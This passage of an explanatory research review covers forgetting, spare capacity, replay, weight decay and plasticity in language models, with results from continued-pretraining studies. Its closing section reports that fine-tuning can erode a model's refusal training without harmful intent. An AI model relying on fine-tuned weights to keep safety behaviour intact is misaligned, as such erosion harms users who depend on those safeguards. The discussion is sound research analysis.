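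The method also worked on a model of more practical size. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on 4 trillion tokens, and pretrained it for another 50 billion with each method. The low-curvature version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning, 42.9 compared with 43.2. But it then forgot 31 percent less when learning mathematics from one dataset, 22 percent less with another, and 35 percent less when learning to follow instructions. It forgot no less when trained on text about music, and the researchers could not explain why.

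Marek and colleagues found something similar with replay. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained at a higher rate, which tends to give lower curvature, forgot less English both with and without replay. So even the forgetting that remains under replay depends on more than how full a model is.

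These comparisons rule out only the simplest version of the fullness explanation, in which size and training length determine how much a model forgets. A model that works equally well with less precise weights may be storing its knowledge in fewer bits, which could leave it with more room. But Allen-Zhu and Li's rounding experiment showed that tolerance of small changes to the weights is an unreliable sign of spare capacity.

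### How both explanations can be right

Replay can help show how much of the damage from overtraining is avoidable. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with two gentler ways of fine-tuning. One used replay, mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text, and the other switched gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one. Both kept good performance on the new task and reduced the damage from overtraining. The model must therefore have had room for a better combination of old and new abilities than standard fine-tuning produced.

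Fragility therefore better explains most of what researchers have seen in models with a billion parameters or more. Fullness explains why replay failed in the 6-million-parameter model, which could not learn both languages well even when it was trained on them together from the start. Nobody has shown that a large commercial model has reached the same limit. The models most likely to reach it are small ones trained on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter, especially if they have to learn something that takes a lot of storage, such as a new language.

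Running out of capacity and forgetting may also be connected. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) cites French's 1991 observation that forgetting comes from overlap between representations, and that sparser representations reduce it. As a model learns more, more circuits share the same weights, and each change to a weight disturbs more of them. A model could therefore become prone to forgetting long before it runs out of capacity.

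### Weight decay and the ability to learn

So far the question has been how much a model loses. A related one is how readily it learns something new, which researchers call plasticity. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that it depends on the strength of weight decay in pretraining, which sets how much each weight shrinks at every step:

new weight = updated weight − (learning rate × decay strength × old weight)

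Weight decay is usually set to 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters using various weight decay values, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. On six sets of reasoning problems, models trained on 20 tokens per parameter did best with a value of 1.0, while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter did best with 0.3.

In the second case, the models pretrained with stronger decay had higher loss before fine-tuning but did noticeably better on the reasoning problems afterwards. Their loss before fine-tuning was 2.621 nats at a strength of 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, compared with 2.609 at the usual strength.

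One possible reason is that models with stronger decay had more spare capacity, since they had memorised less of their training text and some of their attention matrices had a lower rank. Fine-tuning may also have had better features to build on, because these models' internal activity separated positive from negative film reviews, and different news topics, more clearly. Decay made a difference even at 20 tokens per parameter, where models are probably far from full, which suggests that spare capacity is not the main reason. These experiments measured how well the models learned new tasks, not how much they forgot.

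Plasticity can also decline during pretraining. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that larger models lose plasticity later, but doubling a model's size less than doubles the time before this happens. The study also finds signs of plasticity loss in ordinary training on a fixed mixture of languages.

Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, conclude from a theoretical argument that any network's ability to handle new tasks deteriorates if the tasks keep changing. But they define capacity by the loss a network achieves on its tasks, so the result doesn't show that the network has run out of storage. The proof also assumes that every new task differs from the earlier ones by at least a fixed amount and that such differences always affect the loss, so the effects add up without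 limit as the number of tasks grows.

### Learning about new events

If heavily trained models have no spare capacity, they should learn new facts less easily. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six models on educational web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. They then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on news from before and after that date. The scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise a model for favouring one answer.

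| Model | Tokens per parameter before the update | Change in score, later events | Change in score, earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Apart from Llama-3.1-8B, models that had seen more tokens per parameter gained less on later events. The fullness explanation predicts this, but the evidence is weak. With all six models included, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time. The models also differ in design and pretraining data. Within the OLMo2 and Llama-3.2 families, the model with more tokens per parameter is also the smaller one, so its size could explain the smaller gain. Repeating the training for two models changed their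 scores by up to 0.015, more than the gap between OLMo2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B.

The scores may not measure stored facts very well, either. On true-or-false questions about later events, Gemma-3-1B's score rose by 0.11 but its accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points. The model presumably favoured one answer before the update and became more balanced afterwards. Öncel and colleagues also asked about events that happened after the new training text was collected, so the models could not have read about them. Five of the six models still improved, and the average gain was about two thirds as large as on the main set of later events. The researchers attribute this to more up-to-date knowledge and reasoning, but it means much of the gain need not come from memorising particular events.

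Most models also improved on earlier events, apparently because the new text provided accidental replay. Only 30 to 40 percent of its web addresses were new, and earlier collections had already covered the rest. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of their original values.

These averages hide many changes to individual answers. Across 191 versions of the updated models, each additional correct answer came with about 0.6 newly wrong ones. Öncel and colleagues interpret this as interference between facts stored in the same weights. Guessing probably contributes too. If a model was only guessing whether a statement is true, its answer may switch from right to wrong without the model forgetting anything.

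Repeated updates did not make forgetting worse. Öncel and colleagues updated Llama-3.2-3B three times, each with six months of new text. Its score on events before the updates went from 0.536 to 0.535, while its score on the most recent events rose from 0.507 to 0.589. Training on all the text at once gave almost the same result. The model had already been trained on about 2,800 tokens per parameter, but it could still learn new information with almost no overall loss on the older questions.

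### Whether fine-tuning wears away safety training

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Marek and colleagues cite a study by Qi and colleagues that found this can happen even when users have no harmful intent. It is unclear whether spare capacity makes any difference. Neither Marek and colleagues nor Springer and colleagues tested whether fuller models lose their safety training more easily, and Han and colleagues measured only how well models learned it. A refusal habit may take few bits to store. If so, fine-tuning could erase it by disturbing the weights behind it, even in a model with plenty of room. Replay might help, but only with the right examples, because text that resembles web pages may preserve general knowledge without preserving the way a model responds to dangerous requests.
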